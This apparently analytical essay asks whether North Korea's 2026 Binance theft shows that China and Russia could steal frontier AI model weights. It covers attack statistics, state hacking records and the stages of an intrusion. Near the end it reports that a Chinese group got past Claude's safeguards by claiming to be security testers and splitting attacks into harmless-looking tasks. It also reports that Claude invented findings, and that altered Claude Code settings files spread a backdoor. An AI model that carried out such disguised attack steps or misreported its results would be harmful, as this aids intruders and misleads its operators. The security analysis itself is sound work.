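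But Recorded Future also argues that North Korea has the strongest motive to use all of these methods, because better AI would help it steal more money. It would only need to make its existing operations 20% to 30% more productive, not win an AI race. If that is right, North Korea's eagerness is poor evidence of anyone else's, which is a problem for premise 4. The article overstates the point when it calls theft by hacking North Korea's entire source of foreign currency, since the country also trades with China. A weaker financial motive also would not show that China and Russia have a weaker motive overall, because they might want a frontier model for military or economic reasons that matter less to North Korea.

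Early commentary on the Binance theft mostly concerned cryptocurrency. Uren (2026), in *The Ritual Bitcoin Sacrifices Will Continue Until Security Improves*, remarked that with results like these it was no wonder North Korea's hackers had given up on real banks. That shift complicates the argument, since the hackers chose to target exchanges, perhaps because they are easier to rob, and their success there may not carry over to companies they have left alone.

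### One success in 58 attempts

The rough rate of 1.7% per attempt, based on one success and the 57 stopped attempts that Greig reports, may not apply to other attackers and targets. If China were exactly as good at hacking as North Korea, and an AI developer were exactly as well protected as Binance, the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* would give China a 29% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts.

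That figure is imprecise because a wide range of true rates could have produced one success in 58 attempts. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.04% to 9%. There is only a 2.5% chance of one or more successes in 58 attempts at the bottom of the interval, and the same chance of one or none at the top. The table shows what the different rates imply.

| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 20 attempts | At least one success in 58 attempts |
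|---|---|---|
| 0.044% (bottom of the interval) | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| 1.72% (one in 58) | 29% | 64% |
| 9.24% (top of the interval) | 86% | 99.6% |

The 64% in the middle row provides almost no information about North Korea's skill or Binance's defenses. After one success in any large number of attempts, the estimated chance of at least one success in the same number of further attempts is about 63%. One success in 300 attempts, for example, would give about the same figure for the next 300.

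The rate per attempt also depends on what counts as an attempt. ITC.ua's *North Korean hackers are trying to get a job at Binance* reported in 2025 that the exchange received fake résumés every day that it believed came from North Korean hackers. If one arrived each day in 2026, Binance had received about 300 by the day of the theft. Adding them to the 58 other attempts lowers the rate to about 0.3% and the chance of success in 20 attempts from 29% to about 5%. Counting campaigns instead raises the rate. If everything North Korea did to Binance in 2026 was one campaign, the record is one success in one try, and the 95% interval for *p* runs from 2.5% to 100%.

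The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. The attempts on Binance were not, because the attackers had learned about its staff from the failed intrusion in June, as Constantin reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026). It isn't clear whether Binance counts that intrusion among the 57 attempts it stopped. If attackers learn from their failures, their early attempts are less likely than average to succeed and their later ones more likely. Twenty attempts against a new target would then have less than a 29% chance of producing at least one success, while the last twenty of a long series would have a higher chance. This also matters for premise 4, because a state would gain more from each failure if it kept returning to one AI developer than if it spread the same number of attempts over many companies.

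The average success rate can also mislead because targets differ. Suppose that half of all AI developers are so well protected that these methods never work, and that the other half face a 3.4% chance per attempt. The average is still 1.7%, but the chance that at least one of 58 attempts succeeds against a developer picked at random is about 43%, not 64%, because all 58 attempts fail if the developer is well protected.

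A more serious problem is that people are studying Binance because North Korea robbed it. If 100 exchanges each faced 58 attempts with a true success rate of 0.1%, the hackers would be expected to rob five or six of them. An analyst who examined one of those victims would find at least one success in 58 attempts and estimate a rate of 1.7% or more, at least 17 times the true rate. The other 94 or so exchanges would have stopped every attempt, but few of them would publish a count. A fair estimate would need figures from both groups.

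The same selection weakens the bound on capability much less. If North Korea robbed Binance, then it was able to rob Binance, regardless of how many other companies it failed to rob or how the theft became known. Selection can still make such thefts look more common than they are. It also leaves open how much luck was involved, so premise 1 requires repeated success.

### What planners and forecasters need

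A security planner at an AI developer has to decide which attacks the company's defenses should withstand, and the lower bound on state capability may be enough to make that decision. Aschenbrenner expected the infrastructure for securing weights to take many years to build, but a government can quickly decide to attack a company. A planner who waited for evidence that China was trying hard would probably start too late.

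Because the possible loss is so large, precise estimates of the chance of theft are also less important. Suppose a theft would cost a developer $10 billion and a new control costs $50 million. The control is worth buying if it reduces the chance of theft by more than half a percentage point. A planner can often be confident that it does without knowing whether the initial chance is 5% or 50%.

Even so, a planner with a limited budget can't ignore likelihood entirely. Ladish suggests that SL4 might be enough for a company ranked 400th on China's list of targets, while a company near the top needs SL5. North Korea's record can show that a developer should at least be able to stop North Korean methods. Whether the developer should spend far more to stop the best operations China could mount depends partly on how much China wants the weights.

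Knowing that China is at least as skilled as North Korea does little to narrow a forecast of theft without some evidence about how many campaigns to expect. Suppose each Chinese campaign to steal a frontier model's weights has a 5% chance of success. The chance that China steals the weights by the end of 2028 is then zero if it runs no campaigns by that date, about 10% if it runs two, and about 87% if it runs forty.

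Even a sound lower bound on likelihood would only rule out forecasts that are too low. A forecaster would also need evidence of how often well-defended developers stop capable states. That evidence might justify a forecast much lower than the most alarming estimates. The wording of the question also matters, because a theft of weights could stay secret for years. The chance that China steals a model by 2028 may be much higher than the chance that the public knows about it by then.

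## Whether China and Russia have at least the same skills

Premise 3 is that China and Russia have every relevant skill to at least the same degree as North Korea. Chinese and Russian hacks of strong technology companies are better evidence for this than the two countries' much greater size and wealth. Size is weak evidence of skill, and it isn't clear that Russia's hacking force is even larger than North Korea's.

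### How many hackers China and Russia have

A report to Congress estimated that the Chinese military employs up to 60,000 people in support of cyberwarfare, ten times as many as the US military's Cyber Mission Force (Washington Times, 2022). This is the most widely quoted figure for China, and it is about seven times South Korea's 2024 estimate of the number of North Korean hackers.

The 60,000 are probably not all hackers, because the force that does the military's hacking also intercepts communications, jams satellites and wages psychological warfare. In *The Cyberspace Force*, Costello (2025) worked out the structure of China's military cyber units from thousands of recruitment notices, procurement documents and other public records. Costello gives no total and says specific numbers are hard to come by.

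The Ministry of State Security, a civilian agency, and not the military, does most of China's cyber espionage, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022). A former U.S. homeland security official told a July 2026 hearing that the ministry would now be looking at frontier AI companies (Defense One, 2026). The size of its hacking staff is unknown. It also hires contractors of varying quality. Files leaked in 2024 from one of them, i-Soon, showed that the company had broken into foreign governments' networks and that its staff complained about low pay.

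In April 2023 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said that even if all the bureau's cyber agents and analysts worked only on China, Chinese hackers would outnumber them by at least 50 to 1, according to Semafor's *Chinese hackers outnumber FBI agents by at least 50 to 1*. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes him as adding that China's hacking program was bigger than those of all other major nations combined. Wray was speaking to the committee that decides the FBI's budget, so he had a reason to choose a striking comparison. *Joseph Lin Testimony* (Lin, 2026) repeats the ratio but argues that the exact number matters less than China's ability to run many campaigns at the same time. That ability increases *n*, the number of campaigns, more than *p*, the chance that each one succeeds.

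Public figures for Russia are scarcer and much lower. Zecurion, a Russian security company, estimated in 2017 that Russia's military cyber units had about 1,000 people and $300 million a year. The estimate is old and leaves out the civilian spy agencies, one of which carried out the best-known Russian intrusions. But if it was roughly right, Russia had fewer military hackers than North Korea, so an argument that Russia's hackers are at least as skilled needs evidence other than their number.

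China's history shows that a state's size doesn't guarantee skilled hackers. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote in 2022 that American analysts had ridiculed Chinese hacking a decade earlier as simple and sloppy. Costello describes the military's hackers of that period as "smash and grab" operators who often moonlighted. China already had plenty of hackers, but they were poorly organized, with each service looking for software flaws, building tools and buying equipment separately. Costello thinks that merging these efforts after 2015 probably did much to make the hackers more disciplined and technically skilled.

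### What the cyber power rankings measure

Two research institutes have ranked countries by "cyber power", and both put China and Russia well above North Korea. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) sorted fifteen countries into three tiers in 2021. Breaking Defense's *US 'Retains Clear Superiority' In Cyber; China Rising* summarizes the results. *National Cyber Power Index 2022* (Voo, Hemani and Cassidy, 2022), from Harvard's Belfer Center, ranked thirty countries by how far each intended to pursue eight objectives by cyber means and how able it was to achieve them.

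| Ranking | China | Russia | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| IISS, 2021 | Second tier | Second tier | Third tier |
| Belfer Center, 2022, overall | 2nd | 3rd | 14th |
| Foreign intelligence | 2nd | 10th | 25th |
| Growing domestic industry, including by industrial espionage | 1st | 3rd | 21st |
| Financial gain | 2nd | Apparently tied for last | 1st |

The last three rows are individual objectives in the Belfer index.

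Both rankings measure many things a thief doesn't need. Offensive capability was only one of seven categories in the IISS ranking, alongside others such as governance, global leadership and the security of a country's own networks. IISS put only the United States in the first tier, and left China out partly because of China's weak defenses at home. North Korea's domestic defenses were among the worst in the world, but a country can defend its own networks badly and still be very good at breaking into others.

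IISS assessed North Korea's hackers directly, calling their techniques "relatively basic" and judging that they lacked the capability for sustained or sophisticated operations. Experts told NK News at the time that this underestimated them. The assessment looks weaker now, because the hackers have since spent five months working their way into Binance.

Voo and colleagues acknowledge that their Belfer index could not measure the technical complexity of attacks, and that their 2020 edition counted a crude attack as much as a highly sophisticated one. They also relied on public information, so a state that hides its operations well gets a lower rank. Russia's rank for foreign intelligence can't be a good guide to what its hackers can do, because the index put it tenth, behind the Netherlands and Canada, less than two years after the discovery of the SolarWinds hack.

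Newer assessments rate China higher. *The West Should Not Be Complacent About China's Cyber Capabilities* (Beecroft, 2021) warned Western governments not to be reassured by the IISS tiers. Dutch military intelligence now considers China's offensive capabilities equal to those of the United States and says that detection and response are often inadequate against them, according to SC Media's *Chinese, US cyber capabilities reportedly on par*. CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* reaches much the same view, partly because hacking competitions, universities and research institutes train people for the Chinese state.

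The US intelligence agencies were more reserved in March 2026. In her opening statement to the Senate, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) called China and Russia the "most persistent and active" cyber threats and North Korea's program "sophisticated and agile". Read literally, the first phrase describes how much China and Russia do, and the second describes how well North Korea does it. The wording of one speech is weak evidence, and *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026), an article in The National Interest, argues that the underlying assessment understates cyber risks. Still, the statement doesn't compare the three countries' skills and shouldn't be cited as a ranking.

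### What Chinese and Russian hackers have done to technology companies

Five operations are more informative than any ranking because their victims included makers of widely used software, security companies and telephone network operators.

| Operation | Suspected state | Main victims | Time undetected | What the hackers took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2019 to 2020 | Russia | More than 200 organizations, including Microsoft, Cisco and the security company FireEye | About 14 months | Emails, documents and digital certificates |
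| Storm-0558, 2023 | China | Microsoft and 22 organizations that used its email service | About a month in the mailboxes | A Microsoft signing key, then email, including some 60,000 State Department messages |
| Midnight Blizzard, 2023 to 2024 | Russia | Microsoft | About seven weeks | Email of executives and security staff, which helped the hackers reach source code |
| Salt Typhoon, exposed in 2024 | China | At least nine American telecom companies | Probably one to two years | Call records, and some calls and texts |
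| F5, disclosed in October 2025 | China, according to Bloomberg | F5, which makes equipment that manages and protects network traffic | At least a year, according to Bloomberg | Part of its source code and details of flaws it had not yet fixed |

The SolarWinds hackers needed the most patience. SolarWinds sold software for managing networks, and the hackers planted a backdoor, or hidden way in, in its updates. According to *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, some 18,000 organizations installed the backdoor, and the hackers used it to put malware on the networks of the few that interested them. The malware stayed inactive for about two weeks before contacting the hackers, who then controlled every intrusion by hand. The 14 months must include the time the hackers spent inside SolarWinds, because the tampered updates first went out in March 2020 and FireEye exposed the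 operation that December. Even nine months is a long time to go undetected when the victims include a security company.

A Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens. The key let the hackers forge tokens and open other people's mailboxes. It was meant for consumer accounts, but an error in Microsoft's software made it also work for government and business accounts. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

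This is the closest parallel to the Binance theft. In both cases the attackers gained the ability to sign, and the victim's systems then treated them as legitimate. North Korea's hackers misused a signing service without obtaining its keys, whereas the Chinese hackers obtained the key itself.

The Midnight Blizzard intrusion was much less impressive technically. The group, which also carried out the SolarWinds hack for Russia's foreign intelligence service, tried common passwords on many Microsoft accounts until one worked. The account belonged to an old test system and didn't have multifactor login, a measure that RAND includes in its lowest security level. The hackers then used an old test application to get into the company's email, including its executives' accounts. This worked even though Microsoft is far richer than Binance and employs thousands of security specialists.

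American agencies reported in August 2025 that the Salt Typhoon hackers had been succeeding with publicly known flaws in network equipment, which the telecom companies could have fixed. Investigators had found no sign that the hackers used previously unknown flaws. So not all of the Chinese and Russian operations show exceptional skill, and neither do all of North Korea's thefts. Some of them show that large companies leave weaknesses unfixed and that China and Russia keep looking for them.

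But the hackers were consistently good at operating inside a network once they had broken in. At Binance, the North Koreans had malware on a company computer for at least four weeks before the theft. The SolarWinds, Salt Typhoon and F5 intruders seem to have stayed for a year or more, and at F5 they reached the product's source code, which is among the things a software company guards most closely. Staying hidden matters more for stealing model weights than for stealing cryptocurrency, because a thief may have to copy a very large file slowly.

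Chinese hackers stole designs for the American F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property cost more than $50 billion to develop, according to the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. They first broke into less secure contractors and used that access to reach others. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2009 that the hackers had copied several terabytes, roughly the size of a frontier model's weights. North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts don't show that it can steal that much data.

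There is less evidence for Russia than for China. One group at one agency carried out both Russian operations in the table. Russia's military hackers are better known for sabotage, such as cutting off electricity in Ukraine. Sabotage requires some of the same skills, but it doesn't show that they could steal a large file undetected. However, Premise 3 requires only one Russian team capable of stealing from an AI developer, and the SolarWinds team is a strong candidate.

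### What a large state has that North Korea lacks

Large states can also draw on resources outside their hacking teams, such as signals intelligence, the interception of communications. Costello identifies five regional bases in China's Cyberspace Force that collect it, with sites from the northeastern border to the island of Hainan. Intercepted communications can show who works with whom, which North Korea's hackers had to learn about Binance from an engineer's infected computer. Salt Typhoon gave China call records for more than a million people, most of them in the Washington area. Similar records for an AI developer's staff would show an attacker whom to approach and whom to impersonate.

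China and Russia also have professional spy services that can recruit insiders, and hacking can help them choose whom to approach. In a theft discovered in 2015, China took 22 million US government personnel records, including security clearance forms on which applicants list debts, past relationships and foreign contacts, much of which could be used to pressure them. North Korea gets insiders by placing its own technology workers in foreign companies, but a new remote employee starts with little access, while a spy service can approach someone who already has it.

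China's government has legal power over many companies and people important to the technology industry. Its 2017 Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks in China to cooperate with the security services on request. Adam Kozy, who runs a consulting firm, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that Chinese law gives the intelligence services "unfettered access to Chinese firms". North Korea's government has even more power over its citizens, but very few North Korean companies make products that people abroad use. China's legal power is useful against an AI developer only if the developer depends on a Chinese supplier or employs people whom the Chinese government can pressure, for example through relatives in China.

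China's clearest advantage is in zero-days, or unknown software flaws, which it has built a system to collect. Since 2021 its regulations have required companies and researchers to report every flaw they find to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. They may not publish the flaw until the authorities have assessed it, and they may not share it with anyone abroad except the affected product's maker. The Ministry of State Security has a bureau that runs a national database of flaws and reportedly picks out the valuable ones for its hackers. Dakota Cary, an expert quoted by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, said that the policy "effectively weaponizes" the country's security researchers. The commission's *April 30 2026 Hearing Transcript* (2026), from a later hearing, records the same complaint and adds that nobody has to pass the flaws on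 to foreign organizations.

These rules probably produce a steady supply of short-lived flaws. They also require makers to fix known flaws promptly, so the hackers' best opportunity comes after a flaw is reported and before customers install the fix. A flaw that China wants to keep for years has to come from somewhere else. Costello describes a military unit, number 32085, whose parts have long looked for flaws, developed ways around security software and broken encryption. Flaws can also come from victims. Nevo pointed out that a capable attacker could break into the channels people use to report flaws to a software maker. The F5 hackers did something very similar when they took the company's notes on flaws it hadn't fixed.

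In early 2021, hackers whom the United States and its allies later linked to China's Ministry of State Security used several zero-days against servers running Microsoft's Exchange email software. Criminals then used the same flaws, and within days intruders had compromised at least 30,000 victims in the United States and up to 250,000 worldwide. Russia has no reporting law as well documented as China's, but a Russian broker, Operation Zero, offered up to $20 million in 2023 for ways to break into phones and said that it sold only to Russian clients.

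North Korea also uses zero-days, so this is a difference of degree. Microsoft reported in August 2024 that North Korean hackers were using one in Chrome against people in the cryptocurrency business. But North Korea has to find or buy its zero-days without a large domestic software industry or a law that makes thousands of researchers hand over the flaws they find.

### The skill with the least evidence

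China and Russia clearly match North Korea at most stages of a campaign. They can write malware that security software misses, spread through a network, misuse unfamiliar systems and stay hidden. The comparison is least certain at the stage where a North Korean hacker spends weeks pretending to be a recruiter and talks an engineer into running a file.

Chinese and Russian spies deceive people online. The head of Britain's domestic security service said in 2023 that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain through professional networking sites. Microsoft reported the same year that the Russian group Midnight Blizzard was posing as technical support in Microsoft's Teams chat program to obtain logins, and that the campaign had affected fewer than 40 organizations. These campaigns used related skills, but most of the British approaches were attempts to obtain information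 or recruit a source, and the Teams messages were short. Neither case shows that China or Russia matches North Korea at long, personal deceptions aimed at engineers, which North Korea's hackers have practiced on the cryptocurrency industry for years.

That gap probably doesn't undermine premise 3. A convincing fake recruiter needs good English, a plausible website and some knowledge of the industry. A large state can easily buy or develop all of these, and AI tools now make them easier for everyone to obtain. China and Russia also have ways to skip this stage, as they did at Microsoft, where a weak password or a stolen key was enough. And a weakness here would have to be severe to cancel out their advantages at other stages. In the earlier example, a rival with an 80% chance at each of four stages needed only about an 8% chance at the fifth to match North Korea overall.

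Premise 3 therefore looks very likely for China and likely for Russia, where fewer teams have shown the relevant skills. The more literal claim that both are at least as good at *every* skill is harder to prove and may be false.

### Whether the North Korean bound is redundant

If SolarWinds and Storm-0558 already show what Russia and China can do, the lower bound set by North Korea may be true but redundant. We would learn nothing more about Russian or Chinese skills from easier attacks by a less capable state.

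This objection is mostly right about capability. When two lower bounds apply to the same quantity, only the higher one matters. Most of what North Korea did at Binance and Bybit has a Chinese or Russian counterpart on a larger scale or against a stronger company. Examples include going through a supplier and using a victim's own signing system against it.

Hacking takes several skills, and North Korea's record might still set the higher bound for one of them, deceiving engineers. North Korea's example would add the most there, but it is also hardest to apply to other countries there. It sets a bound for China only if China is at least as good at deceiving engineers, and this is the part of premise 3 with the least direct support.

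The common reply is that the public record misses most successful spying, whereas a theft of money is hard to hide, and there is good reason to believe this. Voo and colleagues note that victims may not know about the most sophisticated operations or may not admit to them. Even after an operation is discovered, the damage can stay unclear. Nevo says that the SolarWinds hackers copied very large amounts of information, but that outsiders don't fully know what was in it, because governments keep such things secret and companies play them down. Ladish also argues that most state attacks go undetected, but this argument is slightly weakened by its reliance on leaked records of American hacking, since American hackers may be better at hiding than Chinese or Russian ones.

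Yet undercounting doesn't rescue the North Korean bound on capability. Hidden successes would mean that China and Russia can do even more than the known cases show, which makes the direct evidence stronger and North Korea's record less necessary. The undercount matters for likelihood, where the number of successes counts. Suppose that the public learns of one in five successful Chinese intrusions at technology companies. Ten known cases would then imply about fifty real ones. If the public learns of one in two, there were only about twenty. Nobody knows the true fraction, so the direct record can't settle how often China succeeds. North Korea's thefts give a much better count of successes, though only for one country and one kind of target, and without a count of failures. (North Korea's own spying is as easy to miss as anyone else's.)

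North Korea's record is most useful as evidence about defenders. A company can't excuse Binance's loss as it might excuse SolarWinds, by saying that only a great power could mount such an operation and that no private company could be expected to stop it. Binance lost its money to a small, poor country, and the attackers apparently didn't need intercepted phone calls, a law that supplies them with software flaws or a spy on the staff. China and Russia could use the same methods and keep all of those resources in reserve.

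## Whether North Korea's specialization in theft breaks the comparison

Premise 3 could fail even though China and Russia have broken into stronger companies than Binance. North Korea may be the best in the world at robbing companies because it has practiced this for a decade. Norway, similarly, has fewer than six million people but has won more Olympic medals in cross-country skiing than any other country, and its skiers' times are not a lower bound on how well China's skiers can do. If North Korea is a specialist in the same way, the Binance theft doesn't establish a minimum level of skill for other states.

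North Korea has certainly had practice at theft, and TraderTraitor is not its only theft group. *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* (Gerut, 2026) reports that another group targeted at least 21 cryptocurrency and financial technology firms within two months in late 2025. Its hackers sent job seekers infected coding tests and used AI to fake video interviews from images of real executives and offices. Deceiving engineers is also the skill for which premise 3 has the least support.

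But a specialist's lead carries over to another job only for the tasks the two jobs share. Norway's skiers would probably do well in a long-distance run, which takes similar endurance, but would have no advantage in a swimming race. So the objection depends on how closely stealing model weights resembles stealing cryptocurrency.

### The stages of an intrusion

Both kinds of theft go through roughly the same five stages.

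| Stage | Theft of cryptocurrency | Theft of model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing staff to approach | Engineers who run wallets or payment systems | Engineers who run the systems that train, store or serve models |
| First access | A fake job test, a tampered tool or a supplier | The same methods, or a software flaw or a recruited insider |
| Spreading through the network | From one employee's computer to others | The same |
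| Gaining privileged credentials | The power to authorize payments | The power to read the weights, and to decrypt them if necessary |
| Taking the asset | A few authorized transactions | Copying a very large file out unnoticed |

The first three stages hardly differ. An infected laptop is as useful a starting point at an AI developer as at an exchange, and the methods of moving from it to other systems are general. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* describes thieves who get past multifactor login and into a company's cloud systems by stealing passwords and session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. Stolen cookies would work the same way on cloud systems that held model weights instead of cryptocurrency wallets.

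Stealing cryptocurrency and stealing weights begin to differ in the credentials they require, since the first takes permission to make a payment and the second takes permission to read a file. Many of a developer's machines must be able to read the weights to answer customers' questions, which gives an attacker several places to try. But the developer can give machines that permission without giving it to any engineer.

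The two thefts differ most in how the thief takes the asset. Most of Binance's money left in about 20 minutes, whereas copying one terabyte takes hours even on a fast connection. A patient thief could spread the copying over four weeks, which would require only about 3.3 megabits per second, less than a high-definition film stream uses. But the thief would need access to the weights for all four weeks, and the Binance attackers reached the signing service only on the day of the theft.

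An interruption also hurts someone stealing model weights more than someone stealing cryptocurrency. The Binance thieves lost control of 45% of the money and still had billions of dollars, but half of a model's weights would be close to useless. Cryptocurrency thieves can therefore accept being noticed almost immediately, while someone stealing weights has to stay hidden until the copy is nearly complete.

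North Korea's most specialized skills, such as misusing payment systems and quickly swapping stolen cryptocurrency, are irrelevant to stealing model weights. Stealing weights instead requires copying data quietly, which spies have practiced more than thieves. North Korea's specialization could still matter at the start of an intrusion, when its hackers choose and deceive employees.

### North Korea's work outside theft

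North Korea is also less specialized than the objection implies. In 2014 its hackers broke into Sony Pictures, which was about to release a comedy about killing Kim Jong Un. They spent about two months in the network, copied emails and unreleased films, and then erased the data on thousands of computers. The hackers claimed to have taken 100 terabytes. They published far less, and nobody has confirmed the figure, but Sony apparently didn't notice that the films were being copied out of its network.

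WannaCry was a less skillful operation. This self-spreading ransomware, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries in May 2017. It relied on a tool leaked from the US National Security Agency, and Microsoft had fixed the flaw two months earlier. It did enormous damage but collected only about $140,000 in ransom. It is poor evidence that North Korea can steal quietly, since it drew worldwide attention within a day.

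The intrusion at NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a Russian maker of missiles and satellites, is better evidence. Reuters and the security company SentinelOne reported in 2023 that two North Korean teams had access to its network from late 2021 until May 2022. They could read email and move between parts of the network. It isn't clear whether they took any missile designs. A missile maker presumably expects foreign spies, though perhaps not from a friendly country like North Korea.

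American, British and South Korean agencies warned in a joint advisory in July 2024 that Andariel, a North Korean hacking group, was stealing military and nuclear information around the world. Andariel often got in through known flaws in web servers, so North Korea doesn't depend on fake recruiters. According to American prosecutors, Andariel took more than 30 gigabytes of data from one US defense contractor, much of it from 2010 or earlier.

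South Korean police have reported larger thefts. In 2023 they said Andariel had taken 1.2 terabytes from dozens of companies and other organizations, including information about laser weapons. In 2024 they said Lazarus had copied 1,014 gigabytes from the court system's network by early 2023, though investigators could identify the contents of only 4.7 gigabytes. The court theft is the closest known North Korean parallel to copying a model, because it involved a similar amount of data and lasted many months. However, a court network is probably much easier to steal from than a frontier AI developer.

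Kimsuky has used deception for purposes other than money. Its hackers pose as journalists or academics and may exchange several harmless emails with a target before sending malware. In 2021 South Korea's atomic energy research institute reported an intrusion through its remote-access software, and a South Korean lawmaker linked one of the IP addresses involved to Kimsuky.

North Korea therefore has experience with every stage, including copying large amounts of data. A weaker version of the objection remains, because none of these victims is known to have been as well funded and as alert to North Korean hackers as Binance was. North Korea's best results are in theft, and they come from teams that do little else. But China and Russia have specialist teams too, and the fair comparison is between each country's best teams for the job.

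### Whether China and Russia have comparable practice

China probably has more practice than North Korea at taking large amounts of data. A spreadsheet in the leaked files of the Chinese contractor i-Soon lists data from about 80 foreign targets, including three terabytes of call logs from the South Korean phone company LG U Plus. American prosecutors said i-Soon charged China's security agencies between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Such payments give contractors a reason to keep trying, much as stolen money does for North Korea's hackers.

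The i-Soon files are weaker evidence of great skill. A contractor has a reason to exaggerate its abilities, and the foreign government offices and phone companies may have been easy targets. The files show that China has a market in routine hacking, but they don't show that any particular contractor could steal from a frontier AI developer.

China also has hackers who have stolen money. The US Secret Service said in 2022 that APT41, a Chinese group that had spied for the state, had stolen at least $20 million in American pandemic relief. That is a trivial sum by North Korean standards, and it came from government benefit programs, not companies guarding against hackers.

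Russia's government can use criminal hackers for skills that its own services haven't developed. According to a 2017 American indictment, two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, worked with criminal hackers who broke into Yahoo in 2014. The hackers obtained part of Yahoo's user database and learned to forge session cookies, which let them open mailboxes without passwords. Britain's National Crime Agency said in 2024 that Russian intelligence had also given espionage and hacking tasks to Evil Corp, a criminal group better known for stealing from bank accounts. However, criminals may be less reliable than officers in a secret operation that lasts for months.

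The remaining question is how quickly a large service could learn to deceive engineers if ordered to. North Korea carried out the $625 million Ronin theft five or six years after forming the team behind TraderTraitor. That interval is a poor guide to how long China would need, because North Korea started with much less money and had to learn about a new industry at the same time.

The hacking group Lapsus$ is a more useful example for this one skill. If its members could learn to trick their way into Nvidia and Microsoft without state training, a state service with good English speakers and a few years' funding almost certainly could. Learning to deceive engineers who expect an attack might take longer, because some of that skill comes from failing against real targets. A large state may also be able to skip this stage.

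North Korea's specialization in theft lowers confidence that China and Russia already match it at every skill, but it casts much less doubt on their ability to rob the same companies if they tried.

### How AI tools change the comparison

With AI tools, hackers need less practice for some stages of an attack. *Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026), a study for the security company Expel, describes a North Korean group that infected 2,726 software developers' computers with fairly simple malware. The group used ChatGPT and an AI coding tool, and it used AI to build websites and invent executives for fake companies. Its malware contains 31 identifiers grouped into six teams, which may mean that the group has 31 operators.

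The wallets that the group exposed in the first three months of 2026 held at most $12 million, which some reports treat as the amount stolen. The actual losses are unknown. Separate security devices protected many of the wallets, and Hutchins could trace money from only about 13 of them to an address that North Korea is known to control. Even $12 million would be about one five-hundredth of the Binance theft.

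The group did well at fooling developers and getting malware onto their computers. When a few victims opened the files on work machines, leading security software did not immediately raise an alert, apparently because the malware used the same programming languages as the victims. But Hutchins saw no attempt to spread through a company's network. The study is therefore good evidence that AI can help less skilled hackers gain first access, but it offers no evidence that AI can take them through the later stages. AI also helped some of the victims by finding the malware when they asked it to check the supposed job test.

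A suspected North Korean group went further by misusing its victims' own AI tools. EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026) summarizes Google's findings about attacks on cryptocurrency organizations in North America and Europe. Fake recruiters led employees to imitation video-call pages, where a script presented as a technical fix installed malware. The hackers then altered a settings file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in the victims' internal code repositories. *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that anyone who copied such a repository and opened it in Claude Code would download a backdoor. One altered file could thus spread the intrusion to many colleagues, and the method would work at any company whose engineers share code and use such an assistant.

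North Korea's spies are also experimenting with AI. *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that the South Korean security company Genians found programs for running AI models locally on infrastructure it linked to Kimsuky. A model on the hackers' own machines can sort stolen documents without an AI company seeing them. Reuters could not verify the findings. According to cyberwarrior76 in *THE OFFLINE TURN*, a security blog, Genians itself considers Kimsuky to be still researching and learning. The discovery shows that Kimsuky is interested in these tools, but it doesn't show that they have made its attacks succeed more often.

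Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) has better evidence of AI use at scale. It reports that APT45, also known as Andariel, sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them. Google thinks this would have been impractical without AI.

It is less clear whether AI contributed to the biggest thefts. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reports that TRM Labs thought the hackers behind April's two large thefts appeared to have used AI to choose targets and design their attacks. Experts suspect the same of the Binance theft, but Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, notes that nobody has confirmed it. (The attackers did use one of Binance's internal AI tools to spread through its network.)

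The most detailed account of a state using AI throughout an intrusion concerns China. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful. The hackers told Claude they worked for a security company and were testing defenses. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then mapped networks, wrote code to exploit flaws, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it obtained, while people approved the main steps.

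Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude took two to six hours to extract a database, and a person took five to 20 minutes to review the results. At that ratio, one operator could in principle supervise around 20 intrusions at once. But Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so people had to check its work, and the campaign was far from fully automatic. The attribution to China also relies on Anthropic's own account. The Express Tribune reports that several analysts wanted technical evidence that would let others verify the attribution.

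Anthropic concluded that groups with less experience and money might now be able to run similar attacks. The Chinese group mostly used freely available hacking tools, which North Korea can obtain as easily as China can. By September 2026, CyberScoop reports, Anthropic had made the stronger claim that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. This seems too strong if it covers every skill, because a criminal with a good model still lacks intercepted phone calls and a spy service.

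AI could also widen the gap between states. China has AI companies and a legal supply of newly found software flaws, and it could use both to build tools it doesn't share. Google found hackers experimenting with a model add-on based on more than 85,000 past flaws from a Chinese reporting site. That collection is public, so it gives China no lasting advantage, but a similar tool built on secret flaws would.

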